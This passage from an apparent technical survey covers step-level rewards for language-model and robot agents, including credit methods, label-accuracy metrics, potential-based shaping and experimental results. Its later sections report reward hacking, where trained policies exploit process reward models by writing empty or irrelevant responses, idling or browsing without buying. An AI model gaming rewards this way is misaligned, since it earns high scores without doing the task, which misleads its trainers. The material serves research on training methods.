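These credits also telescope, to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so an agent can't earn more by repeating searches that add nothing. Each credit depends on what one tool call returned. But the method measures how well the frozen model could answer now, which may differ from the agent's chance of success if it keeps searching. For example, a search that returns a promising link may not make the answer easier to predict until the agent opens the page.

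*TRACE* deals with this delay by giving each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two calls. This breaks the exact sum. On BrowseComp-Plus, the smaller model scored 30.0% with no step credit, 34.7% and 35.6% with moderate averaging windows, and 28.9% with the longest window tested, presumably because the longest window credited calls with progress they hadn't caused.

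The ablation of the formula is the most useful result for judging the labels. All four versions trained the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Credit for a tool call | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---:|
| None (GRPO) | 30.0% |
| Change in log-probability | 32.4% |
| Change divided by the remaining gap | 34.6% |
| Log-ratio of the gaps | 35.5% |

Each figure comes from one training run, so the ranking of the last two is uncertain. All three methods of assigning credit to steps did better than using no step credit.

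The method requires a short answer that the trainer knows in advance. The address change has no such answer, because success is a change in the shop's database. A trainer could have the frozen model predict the sentence "the address has been changed", but an agent might make that sentence more likely just by writing something similar. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026), which checks a model's confidence and correctness partway through mathematical solutions, has a related restriction because it assumes that answers come in a structured format.

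### Credit from attention

A language model's *attention weights* determine how strongly it draws on each earlier part of the text when it produces the next token. *ATTNSR* (2026) uses them to decide which steps share in the outcome. It adds up the attention from each step $j$ to each earlier step $k$, giving a weight $G[j,k]$, and then traces relevance backwards from the last step $K$:

$$a_K = 1, \qquad a_k = 0.85 \sum_{j>k} a_j\, G[j,k].$$

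A step becomes relevant if the last step attends to it, or if it influenced another step that the last step attends to. The method adjusts for the model's tendency to attend to recent text and converts the results into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. The extra reward for an intermediate step is

$$s_k = 0.25\, C\,(R - \bar{R})\, p_k,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is a running average of outcomes and $C$, between 0 and 1, is lower when the attention is spread thinly or the model's layers disagree.

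The method assumes that the steps later decisions attend to are the ones that mattered. The paper treats this as a heuristic and says that attention doesn't establish cause. Even with better attention, every intermediate step in a successful run would get a reward of zero or more, because the sign of $s_k$ depends only on the outcome. In the eight-step address change, the decision to go back probably attends strongly to the wrong order's page, so the method would give the wrong click a sizeable share of the reward when it should get a penalty.

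Unlike RUDDER, *ATTNSR* keeps the full outcome reward and adds the intermediate rewards to it. The total for a run is therefore $R + 0.25\,C\,(R-\bar{R})$ rather than $R$, and this difference could in principle change which policy is best.

On ALFWorld, the success rate after training rose from 91.2% to 97.1%, or from 250 to 266 of 274 tasks. WebShop showed no clear gain, and a gain of 2.3 percentage points on the science game ScienceWorld was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Each result comes from one training run per method. A method in which a language model judged each turn solved 265 of the ALFWorld tasks, one fewer.

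The paper also tested a position-based rule, which is rare in work on language-model agents. The rule divided the intermediate reward in proportion to the step number, so step 6 got twice as much as step 3. Training with it reached 92.3%, or three more tasks than training on outcomes alone. It was ahead after the first quarter of training (43.4% against 36.5%) but well behind at the halfway point (59.9% against 69.3%). The position rule also lacked the confidence factor $C$, which often made its rewards larger, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention. But the result makes it unlikely that just any intermediate reward would have produced the same gain.

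## How the accuracy of step labels is checked

The address change example has a column with the true value of every page. In real tasks, nobody can look up how far along a web agent or a robot is, so researchers compare the labels with things they can observe, such as elapsed time, the result of the run, people's judgements of single steps, or the success of an agent that uses the labels.

### Agreement with time order

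Training a policy on each of several hundred robot tasks just to test one progress score would cost too much. Earlier work usually checked whether the score rose smoothly in a few expert videos. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* turned this eye test into a number, the *value-order correlation* (VOC). It is the rank correlation between the predicted scores $v_1, \dots, v_T$ and the order of the frames. If no two scores are equal,

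$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\operatorname{rank}(v_t) - t\big)^2}{T(T^2-1)}.$$

A score that rises throughout gets 1, and one that falls throughout gets −1.

The rationale is that an expert's progress only goes up. The paper defines the value of frame $t$ in an expert's run as $t/T$, so the metric and the linear label share an assumption, and the linear label scores a perfect 1 by construction. A model that only counts frames also scores 1 on any run, even one where the robot drops the cup halfway and never picks it up.

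A perfectly accurate score can get a lower VOC than a step counter. On the eight-step address change, the true chance of success gets a VOC of 0.95 because it falls at the wrong order and stays flat at the help page. On the failed run, the true values are 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0, which rank 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1. The squared differences between these ranks and the step numbers add up to 20, so the VOC is $1 - 120/120 = 0$. A step counter gets a VOC of 1 on both runs.

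Wang and colleagues recorded robot runs that include repaired mistakes. They warn of this problem and also compare predicted order with reference labels that account for stages and errors. Zhao and colleagues' clothes-folding correction would also barely change the metric's value, because their labels fall at apparent setbacks but still follow time almost perfectly overall.

The paper that introduced VOC contains good evidence of the shortcut. When Gemini 1.5 Pro received the frames of a video in order, it tended to predict steadily rising progress whatever happened, and successes and failures had similar VOC scores. The paper's method, GVL, therefore shuffles the frames and identifies only the first one, so the model has to work out the order from the images. With shuffling, a VOC threshold of 0.5 classified attempts at simulated two-armed tasks as successes or failures with 71% accuracy,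 when about half of the attempts succeeded. However, VOC still treats the original time order as the right answer.

A low VOC is also hard to interpret, since the model, the video or the robot's behaviour could be the cause. GVL's average was −0.01 on DROID, a large collection of household recordings, and the researchers traced low scores there to poor camera angles and hidden objects. They also say the metric doesn't suit tasks such as stirring, where the frames have no unique order.

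Still, a score that can't put the steps of a clean demonstration in order is probably not much use. The same researchers weighted robot demonstrations by the change in GVL's score and tested the resulting policies on seven real tasks, with ten trials each. Weighting improved results on four of the five tasks where VOC was above 0.4 and made no difference on the fifth. It worsened results on the two tasks where VOC was below 0.2.

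*TimeRewarder* (2025) uses VOC on held-out expert videos as evidence that its rewards are well shaped. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses VOC only on clean successes and checks separately whether the score drops and rebounds around retries that people have marked. The second approach is safer because the scores of most evaluated models follow elapsed time when it diverges from the state of the task, according to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

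### Separation of successes from failures

Comparing the scores of good and bad runs shows whether a model is only counting frames, since such a model scores both similarly. *SRPO* (2025), for example, reports time correlation along with several measures of how far apart the scores of 700 successful and 300 failed robot runs are.

RePro, the training method in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, has a language-model agent estimate its progress while acting and again after the run, when it knows the outcome. The main metric is the average gap between successes and failures at the same step number:

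$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{t=1}^{15}\big(\mu^{\text{success}}_t - \mu^{\text{failure}}_t\big),$$

where each $\mu_t$ is the mean estimate at step $t$, in percentage points. Shorter runs keep their last estimate up to step 15. Other metrics count the transitions that don't go down (*monotonicity*) and the runs with at least one drop of more than ten points (*decline rate*). These are the results for the shopping benchmark WebShop:

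| Estimates | Gap | Monotonicity, successes | Monotonicity, failures | Decline rate, successes | Decline rate, failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| While acting, 1.5B model | 1.86 | 99.99% | 100.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| While acting, 3B | 1.11 | 99.34% | 99.32% | 2.72% | 3.01% |
| While acting, 7B | −0.01 | 99.98% | 99.94% | 0.15% | 0.42% |
| RePro, in hindsight, 1.5B | 6.37 | 99.60% | 99.26% | 1.28% | 2.88% |
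| RePro, in hindsight, 3B | 31.62 | 100.00% | 92.76% | 0.03% | 30.58% |
| RePro, in hindsight, 7B | 19.34 | 99.99% | 95.72% | 0.02% | 20.07% |

The gap is useful because it exposes two kinds of uninformative estimate. While acting, the smallest model raises its estimate almost linearly with time ($R^2$ of about 0.97) in both successes and failures, and the largest model hardly changes its estimate. Both have monotonicity close to 100% because their estimates rarely fall.

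The comparison between the top and bottom halves of the table is less fair. The hindsight prompt includes the outcome, along with instructions that the final value should be near 100 after a success and that values should generally not decrease. Part of the gap and part of the monotonicity therefore come from the instructions. The two larger models also report almost no setbacks in successful runs. Successful WebShop runs may have few setbacks, or the models may not be lowering their estimates when the agent takes a detour. None of these metrics can distinguish between the two explanations.

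A large gap can occur with any ranking of the steps inside a run. If every run has 15 steps, shuffling the scores within each run at random leaves the gap unchanged, because the gap depends only on the average score of each group.

Worse labels can even get a larger gap. For the eight-step success and the failed address change, copied outcomes get the maximum gap of 100 points, although they give every step in a run the same score. Linear labels get 77. The true chances of success get only 65, because the failed run was ahead from step 2 to step 4, before the agent cancelled the order. Much of each gap also comes from padding, which repeats a short run's final score up to step 15.

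### Human labels for agent steps

The most direct test for language-model agents is *AgentProcessBench*. Fan and colleagues had five models each attempt the same 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks, which gave 1,000 runs. The benchmarks are HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), GAIA (web research), BFCL (calls to software tools) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Annotators marked each step as useful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1), under the rules described in the first section.

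Annotator agreement was 89.1%, or a Cohen's κ of 0.767 after correcting for chance. Because the annotators could see labels from three language models, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without seeing those labels. The new labels matched the old ones on 84.06% of steps. The final labels matched the three models' labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators didn't just copy them.

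The fourth column gives the estimated accuracy of labels that copy the final outcome to every step, with +1 in a successful run and −1 in a failed one. These estimates are based on the published step shares. The last column gives the accuracy of the best language-model judge on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Useful steps in failed runs | Harmful steps in successful runs | Copied outcome matches people (estimate) | Best judge |
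|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 14.0% | 73% | 76.7% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 12.4% | 66% | 79.7% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.8% | 59% | 81.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 8.0% | 66% | 83.4% |

Overall, copied outcomes would match about 65% of the human labels, barely more than the 63% from calling every step useful. Changes in linear labels, which are positive throughout a success and zero throughout a failure, would match the signs of only about 40%. Most of the mismatches come from failed runs, especially on BFCL, where nearly two thirds of the steps in failures were useful.

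Fan and colleagues scored 20 language models as judges on two metrics. *Step accuracy* is the share of steps the judge labels correctly. *First-error accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge identifies the first harmful step, or correctly reports that there is none. ProcessBench uses a similar measure.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
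| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking (best open model in a small size) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Newer models may well do better, but there isn't much room to improve step accuracy. The best score is only a few points below the 84% at which a second group of people reproduced the labels, so some of the remaining errors may reflect ambiguity in the rubric. Finding the first error is harder than labeling each step. Eight of the eleven smaller open models scored 60% or less on step accuracy, which is lower than they would have scored by calling every step useful.

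The study breaks down the errors of two judges, and both gave +1 too often. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled useful. This matters for progress labels because neutral steps include the detours that linear labels wrongly reward. Fan and colleagues point out that whether such a step was useful often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use what it found.

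Step quality and final success are related, but imperfectly. Across judges, accuracy on steps correlated at 0.81 with accuracy at predicting the outcome, although some Llama and Qwen models that predicted outcomes equally well differed markedly on steps. Among the agents, Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of useful steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and so an error could affect fewer steps.

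### Robot tests with setbacks

Robot researchers often ask people for less than a score for every moment. ProgRM's phone test measures errors only at key steps, and Event2Reward counts how often predictions fall after a marked loss. RoboPulse, the benchmark in *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 1,800 pairs of moments from 816 tasks. A judge must decide whether the second moment in each pair shows progress or regression. Half of the pairs show progress and half show regression, so guessing gets 50%.

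The benchmark groups pairs by the size of the change. It measures a forward change as a share of the remaining progress, and a backward change as a share of the progress made so far. Changes of up to a third count as "small".

| Judge | Small changes | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robo-Dopamine | 80% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| GVL | 63% | 72% | 78% | 71% |
| VLAC | 61% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
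| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 67% | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% | 62% | 53% |

General-purpose models scored close to chance on small changes, which are the ones a step reward depends on. Robo-Dopamine has some advantage on this benchmark, because it shares authors with the benchmark and was trained to predict the same normalised changes that the benchmark uses to measure the difference within each pair.

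Ji and colleagues had annotators mark key frames in expert demonstrations. They left out every stretch where progress paused, went back and forth or was ambiguous, then interpolated progress linearly between the key frames of the rest. Since progress only rises in what remains, a "regression" pair must be two frames of a successful demonstration in reverse order. A judge can therefore pass by recognising which frame came first, even if it has never been shown a real setback such as a dropped object. The test is stricter than VOC because a judge given only two moments can't count frames, but it still depends on time order.

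Ji and colleagues also propose metrics for whole runs. One is the *cumulative regret area*, the average distance between current progress $\Phi_t$ and the best progress so far:

$$\text{CRA} = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(\max_{k \le t}\Phi_k - \Phi_t\Big).$$

With the true values as $\Phi$, the metric is 0.011 for the eight-step address change, because of its brief visit to the wrong order, and 0.15 for the run that ends in cancellation. With a step counter as $\Phi$, it is 0 for both. The metric is designed to assess the robot and works only if the progress model is already accurate. If people have confirmed that a setback occurred, the metric can test the progress model instead.

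In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) recorded real setbacks. Their 2,792 test runs cover 35 tasks, and some runs share the same initial error but continue differently. The robot either carries on without fixing the error, fixes it, or tries to fix it and fails. Annotators marked the moment when the result of the attempted repair became visible. A model that rewards any movement resembling a repair will therefore score the failed repairs incorrectly.

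### Success in search or training

Developers mostly want labels that produce better agents, so they often test whether the labels do. But an agent's success also depends on exploration, the policy's architecture, how the task resets and the dynamics of the environment. Zhang and colleagues list these factors in their survey of progress rewards and conclude that a better policy doesn't show that the reward measures progress faithfully.

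In RePro's pilot experiment, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 42.8% of WebShop tasks. When given example runs with progress estimates made in hindsight, to guide its own estimates, it succeeded in 47.3%. In a control that used the same examples with random percentages and made-up explanations, it still succeeded in 45.3%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the estimates being meaningful.

Training shows a similar mixture. For the 3-billion-parameter model, RePro raised the best success rate from 71.88% to 83.59%. Imitating example runs and then using ordinary reinforcement learning, without progress rewards, reached 78.91%, which accounts for 60% of the gain. For the other two model sizes, most of the gain required the rest of the method, a difference that the final success rates alone would not have shown.

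A judge that labels steps more accurately can still be worse at choosing among attempts. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at GAIA questions, first by predicted success and then by step scores. DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode, with 60.2% step accuracy on GAIA, chose a correct attempt for 64.2% of questions, compared with 58.5% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview without thinking, which had 73.8% step accuracy. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so the difference would be only three questions.

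### A test set for five kinds of error

A small test set could distinguish between the errors described in the earlier sections. Each item would be a pair of states for which people can agree whether progress rose, fell or stayed the same, without estimating by how much. The table applies this test to the address change, with wrong answers in bold. The recipe labels are ProgRM's.

| Case | States | Correct answer | Linear | Copied outcome | Recipe |
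|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detour | Before and after the help page | Same | **0.500, 0.625** | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Undone progress | Address typed, then order cancelled | Fall | **0, 0** | **0, 0** | **0.8, 0.8** |
| Repeated state | Orders page after steps 1 and 3 | Same | **0.125, 0.375** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Partial progress in a failed run | Address typed, in the failed and the direct run | Same | **0, 0.8** | **0, 1** | 0.8, 0.8 |
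| Runs of different length | Address typed, in the direct and the eight-step run | Same | **0.800, 0.875** | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Control: real progress | Orders page, then the right order | Rise | 0.375, 0.500 | **1, 1** | 0.2, 0.4 |

The control is essential because a model that always outputs 0.5 would pass four of the other five cases. The test also needs a tolerance for counting two outputs as the same, such as a quarter of the typical rise in the control pairs. With 100 pairs per case, the standard error of each case's accuracy would be at most five percentage points.

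The existing checks cover only some of the errors in this table. Linear labels have a perfect VOC within any successful run, despite all these errors. Human step labels mark detours and undone progress, but each label rates a step only within its own run. A judge could therefore match every label and still score the same page differently in two runs. To compare runs, a developer needs matching states, which are easiest to find in a simulated website where a program can check that both the page and the database match.

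A test with repeated states should also include moments that look alike but represent different amounts of progress. Otherwise, a model with no memory would pass. Liu and colleagues include such runs, in which a robot repeats an action and only the history shows how many times it has done so. They also found that a model can score well on forward progress and memory but respond poorly when progress is lost, so a developer should report the three scores separately instead of averaging them.

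## What label errors do to reward models, search and training

The damage from a wrong label depends on how a developer uses it. The developer can train a process reward model (PRM) on the label, let an agent choose actions using the PRM's scores, or use those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### One wrong label in three uses

In the eight-step address change, the linear rule gives the wrong order's page a label of 0.25. After training on this run and the direct one, a PRM that gets only the current page scores the orders page at 0.233, slightly below the wrong order's page. The mistake doesn't show up in the training loss or in a test on held-out runs labeled by the same rule.

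The mistake affects a search on only some pages. On the orders page, the agent correctly prefers the right order (0.508) to the wrong one (0.25). But suppose the agent is already on the wrong order's page and can either reload it or go back. Reloading leads to a page scored 0.25 and going back leads to one scored 0.233, so an agent that always picks the highest score reloads until it runs out of steps.

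In reinforcement learning, the effect of a label error depends on whether the reward is the score itself or the change in the score. If it is the score, the agent receives another 0.25 every time it reloads. If it is the change, the agent receives 0.017 for opening the wrong order, nothing for reloading and −0.017 for going back, so the total reward for the detour is zero.

### Why search selects overrated steps

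An agent that picks the best-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose several actions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is about the noise in a label from eight rollouts. The highest score then exceeds the true value by 0.19 on average with 4 candidates, 0.26 with 8 and 0.42 with 64.

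That is harmless if the candidates really are equally good, but it can do serious damage if the overrated action is fatal. Suppose the agent has typed the address, and its policy proposes cancelling the order 2% of the time. The scoring model, trained only on successful runs, treats the cancellation notice as a confirmation and scores cancelling above saving. The table compares this with the choice on the orders page, where the policy proposes the right order 40% of the time and the model scores it correctly.

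| Candidates per step | Agent opens the right order | Agent cancels the order |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 4 | 87% | 8% |
| 16 | >99.9% | 28% |
| 64 | >99.9% | 73% |

After the first few candidates, searching more adds little benefit, but the damage from scoring errors keeps growing. A wide search can therefore be dangerous even when the scoring model is right about almost every action.

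In practice, large searches often improve accuracy. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues and used it to choose among 1,024 answers to each problem. On the MATH benchmark, it reached 62.6% accuracy, against 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer. Setlur and colleagues found that beam search with their step scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. Search with AgentPRM also improved results on WebShop. These results measure final accuracy, not how often the search chose an overrated step. Zainullina and colleagues found some evidence of such errors in software repair, where search raised the critic's scores on runs that failed.

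Reinforcement learning also selects for high PRM scores, and on a larger scale. Cheng and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 updates with 512 responses each, which gives the policy up to 512,000 chances to find something the PRM overrates.

### Paying for levels and paying for changes

If a trainer pays the linear label itself after every step, a successful run of $T$ steps earns

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T} = \frac{T+1}{2}.$$

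This is 4.5 for the eight-step address change and 3.0 for the direct one, so the three wasted steps add 1.5 to the agent's reward. If the trainer rewards only the change in the label, each step gets $1/T$ and both runs total 1. More accurate labels wouldn't fix the first scheme, which rewards each step with the label itself, because the longer run would get a higher total even if every label were the true chance of success.

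An agent that learns to exploit levels will waste more than three steps. The PRM above scores the page with the typed address at 0.838, so the agent can wait there and earn 0.838 per step. With a limit of 30 steps, waiting until the last step to save earns 24.2, while saving immediately earns 3.3. Adding a reward of 1 for success would hardly change the comparison.

Rewarding changes in the raw linear labels has a subtler problem. Training algorithms usually credit an action with its own reward and later ones, but not earlier ones. From the orders page, the direct run has four steps left at 0.2 each, or 0.8, and the long run has seven at 0.125 each, or 0.875. Opening the wrong order therefore gets more credit than opening the right one, although both runs total 1. This happens because $T$ depends on what the agent does later. A trained model that scores the current page doesn't have this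 problem, because its score for the orders page is the same whichever order the agent opens next.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when extra step rewards are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, be any score that depends only on the state. For a step from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, add the bonus

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

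to the ordinary reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount that the agent's objective already uses. They proved that a policy is optimal with these bonuses exactly when it is optimal without them. For any bonus that doesn't have this form, there are environments in which it changes the best policy.

The proof for a single run is short. Discounting each bonus and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

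because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same power of $\gamma$. The starting term, $\Phi(s_0)$, is the same for every policy. The final term is the same only if every way of ending a run has the same potential, which trainers normally set to zero. This includes runs that end at a step limit.

The recipe labels from *ProgRM* show why the ending matters. They leave a cancelled order at 0.8. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and its failures end on pages labelled 0, while policy B succeeds 50% of the time and its failures end on pages labelled 0.8. If the trainer pays 1 for success plus the change in the label, A earns $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ on average and B earns $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.4$. The worse policy wins. With a final potential of zero, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.5. Saving the address then earns $1 - 0.8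 = 0.2$, and cancelling the order earns −0.8, which removes everything the agent had collected on the way. (If the change in the label is the only reward, the equivalent condition is that the final label equals the outcome.)

### Safe bonuses can still slow learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, and training may never get there. Without a discount, the potential-based bonuses from some state onwards add up to $-\Phi(s)$, so an action taken there gets total credit of $R - \Phi(s)$ instead of $R$. If the chance of success from that state is $V$, the average square of this credit is

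$$V(1-V) + (V-\Phi)^2.$$

A potential equal to the true value makes the credit as small as possible, which reduces noise in the updates, but a bad potential adds noise. In a state with a 0.1 chance of success, the average squared credit is 0.10 without shaping and 0.58 with a potential of 0.8. With that potential, the agent would need roughly six times as many visits to learn what to do there.

A learned critic can eventually correct for this, but only after it has learned the potential's errors. Suppose the potential rates the help page 0.2 too high, and training uses generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.5$ and an untrained critic that gives every page the same value. Opening the page earns a reward of 0.2, and closing it earns $-0.2$. The later reward counts only half, so opening the page gets a credit of $0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = +0.1$. The agent will learn to open the page,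 and will stop only once the critic has learned that closing it earns $-0.2$.

### When the bonuses don't cancel

Several routine adjustments to rewards break the guarantee.

*Clipping* negative rewards to zero is probably the most dangerous. If the potentials are the true values for the address change task, opening the wrong order should give a reward of −0.10 and going back should give +0.10. With clipping, opening the wrong order gives zero instead, so each trip there and back adds 0.10. Ten trips give as much reward as completing the task, even though every score is correct.

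With *multi-step windows*, each step's reward is the rise in the label over the last few steps, for example three. If the starting label is 0, three-step rewards add up to the sum of the last three labels rather than just the last label. With recipe labels, the direct address change receives $0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.4$, while an agent that waits for two steps before saving receives $0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6$. This extra reward for waiting may be another reason why *ProgRM*'s agent did worse with a three-step window.

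*Per-group normalisation* subtracts the average step reward of a group of runs from each step's reward. The two successful address changes have 13 steps and a combined reward of 2, so the average is 0.154. The subtraction changes the direct run's total from 1 to +0.23 and the long run's from 1 to −0.23. This favours short runs, which is fairly harmless here. In a group where most steps have negative rewards, the same subtraction adds a positive amount to every step and favours long runs.

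A mismatched discount has a milder effect. If the objective discounts future rewards but the trainer rewards each step with the plain difference, $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$, the step also gets a small, unintended reward for the level of $\Phi$, equal to $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s_t)$.

### Values, advantages and a second policy

The theory of value and advantage rewards follows the same pattern. The proof by Jia and colleagues that advantages are safe step rewards rests on one identity. With advantages under any fixed policy $\mu$ as rewards, the expected total for a policy $\pi$ is

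$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu),$$

where $J$ is the expected total of the original rewards. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. On average, the advantage is the original reward plus the change in $\mu$'s value, so this is potential-based shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential.

In the counterexample for values, an agent enters a left or a right room and then picks one of two actions. The actions in the left room give rewards of 1 and 0, and those in the right room give 2/3 and 1/2. The reference policy $\mu$ goes left and picks the action with reward 0. In the right room, it would pick the action with reward 1/2.

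| Route | Real reward | Total of $\mu$'s values ($Q^\mu$) | Total of $\mu$'s advantages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left room, better action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right room, better action | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.67 |

Entering the right room has a value of 1/2 under $\mu$ because of the reward available there. A trainer who rewards the agent with that value for entering, and then rewards the action inside, counts the same expected reward twice. As a result, the agent goes right and loses a third of the best possible reward.

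Real labels only approximate advantages, and Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss. If the learned scores have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ and training finds the best policy for those scores, that policy falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the run length and $C \ge 1$ measures how poorly the data cover the states and actions that policies might visit. With 50 steps and perfect coverage, an error of 0.01 per step already raises the bound to 1. Since total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. It describes the worst case, in which the errors all favour the same bad policy. Optimisation, unfortunately, looks for exactly such policies.

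Setlur and colleagues ask which policy's advantages speed up learning. Besides the usual credit from outcomes, they credit each action with its advantage under a second policy, the *prover*, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a).$$

Using the agent's own advantages would add nothing, since the training algorithm already computes them from outcomes. The main theorem, proved for an idealised setting with exact values, gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the agent's actions, and falls when the prover and the agent rank those actions in opposite orders.

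A convenient prover runs the agent's own policy $K$ times and keeps the best attempt, which raises a success chance of $q$ to $1-(1-q)^K$. For two actions with chances of 0.02 and 0.05, four attempts widen the gap from 0.03 to 0.11. For the wrong and the right order, with chances of 0.45 and 0.70, four attempts shrink the gap from 0.25 to 0.08. A stronger prover therefore helps distinguish a weak agent's actions but can make a good agent's actions harder to tell apart.

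The formula credits an action only with its own advantage under the prover, leaving out the advantages of later actions. If it included them, and each action had a fixed result, the total would be $R - V^\mu(s)$, the outcome minus a number that doesn't depend on the action. The bonuses would then cancel, and the expected update would point the same way as with outcomes alone. Leaving out the later advantages prevents this cancellation and so provides extra guidance, but it also gives up the guarantee about the best policy. This is why the prover's advantages mustn't conflict too much with the agent's.

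In experiments on mathematics with two Gemma models, this method was over 7% more accurate than reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. Using a strong prover's $Q$-values as the reward instead led to policies that only rephrased the question. A strong prover can succeed after any number of rephrasings, so each one receives nearly the full reward.

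### Policies that exploit step scores

Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of failure in detail. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. In their example, a model writes three steps of general planning and then six steps of flawed calculation. The planning steps have high scores, so summing makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, and the model learns to plan without solving anything.

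Their alternative uses the minimum step score. If step $w$ has the lowest score in the response, $w$ and every step before it get that score as credit, and the steps after it get zero. Adding ten good steps therefore can't make up for one bad one. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for one 7-billion-parameter model. Except in the row for summed scores, the results after training come from the best saved checkpoint.

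| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, after 80 updates | about 30% |
| Minimum step score | 49.3% |
| Correct final answer | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. Training with the minimum score instead only delayed the problem. After about 270 updates, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The policy had learned to write empty or irrelevant responses, such as a birthday greeting. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its scores can't reflect that nothing follows, and it gave these responses high scores.

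Using known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems made training stable and improved accuracy for all three models tested. However, the four-point gain in the table depends on one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 40 problems.

The same paper reports a real case of the normalisation problem. When the trainer subtracted an average score per step, responses with more steps lost more, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step.

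This PRM was trained on human labels, so careful annotation evidently doesn't prevent exploitation. Checking the final answer doesn't fully prevent it either. In a run that combined both rewards but doubled the step scores, the model produced long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

The minimum also suits mathematics better than agent tasks, because one mistake usually makes a solution wrong, but an agent can often recover. In the eight-step address change, the lowest advantage is the −0.10 for opening the wrong order. The agent then goes back and opens the right order, but those steps would get no credit because they come after the minimum.

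*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent cases. In ALFWorld, a simple rule gave each step a reward of 1 unless the step was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. Agents responded by looking around, checking their inventory and examining objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training, agents trained with the rule did much worse than agents trained with no step reward.

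| Step reward added to outcome training (GRPO) | Success in familiar rooms | Success in new rooms |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Decision model | 72.1% | 82.9% |

In the last row, the reward comes from a general-purpose model that judges, yes or no, whether each step made progress. With this reward, idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%. Each row reports a single training run, but the differences are large.

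In the second case, good scores still produce a bad reward. The trainer compares each step's score with the average for all steps in the group. In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases score low and searches score high. The agent then learns to browse more and buy less, although it can only succeed by buying something. Fan, Zheng and colleagues solved this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind. They recommend checking the average score for each kind of action before the first update, which would have revealed the problem with little effort.

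The thumbs-down errors of *ProgRM*'s agents belong here too, since their reward models could still score the wrong action highly.

### Gains from step rewards

In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) report one of the clearer successes for agents. They trained a PRM to judge single actions on a phone screen and used its scores as the reward for an agent on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks.

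| Method | Success rate | Tasks solved |
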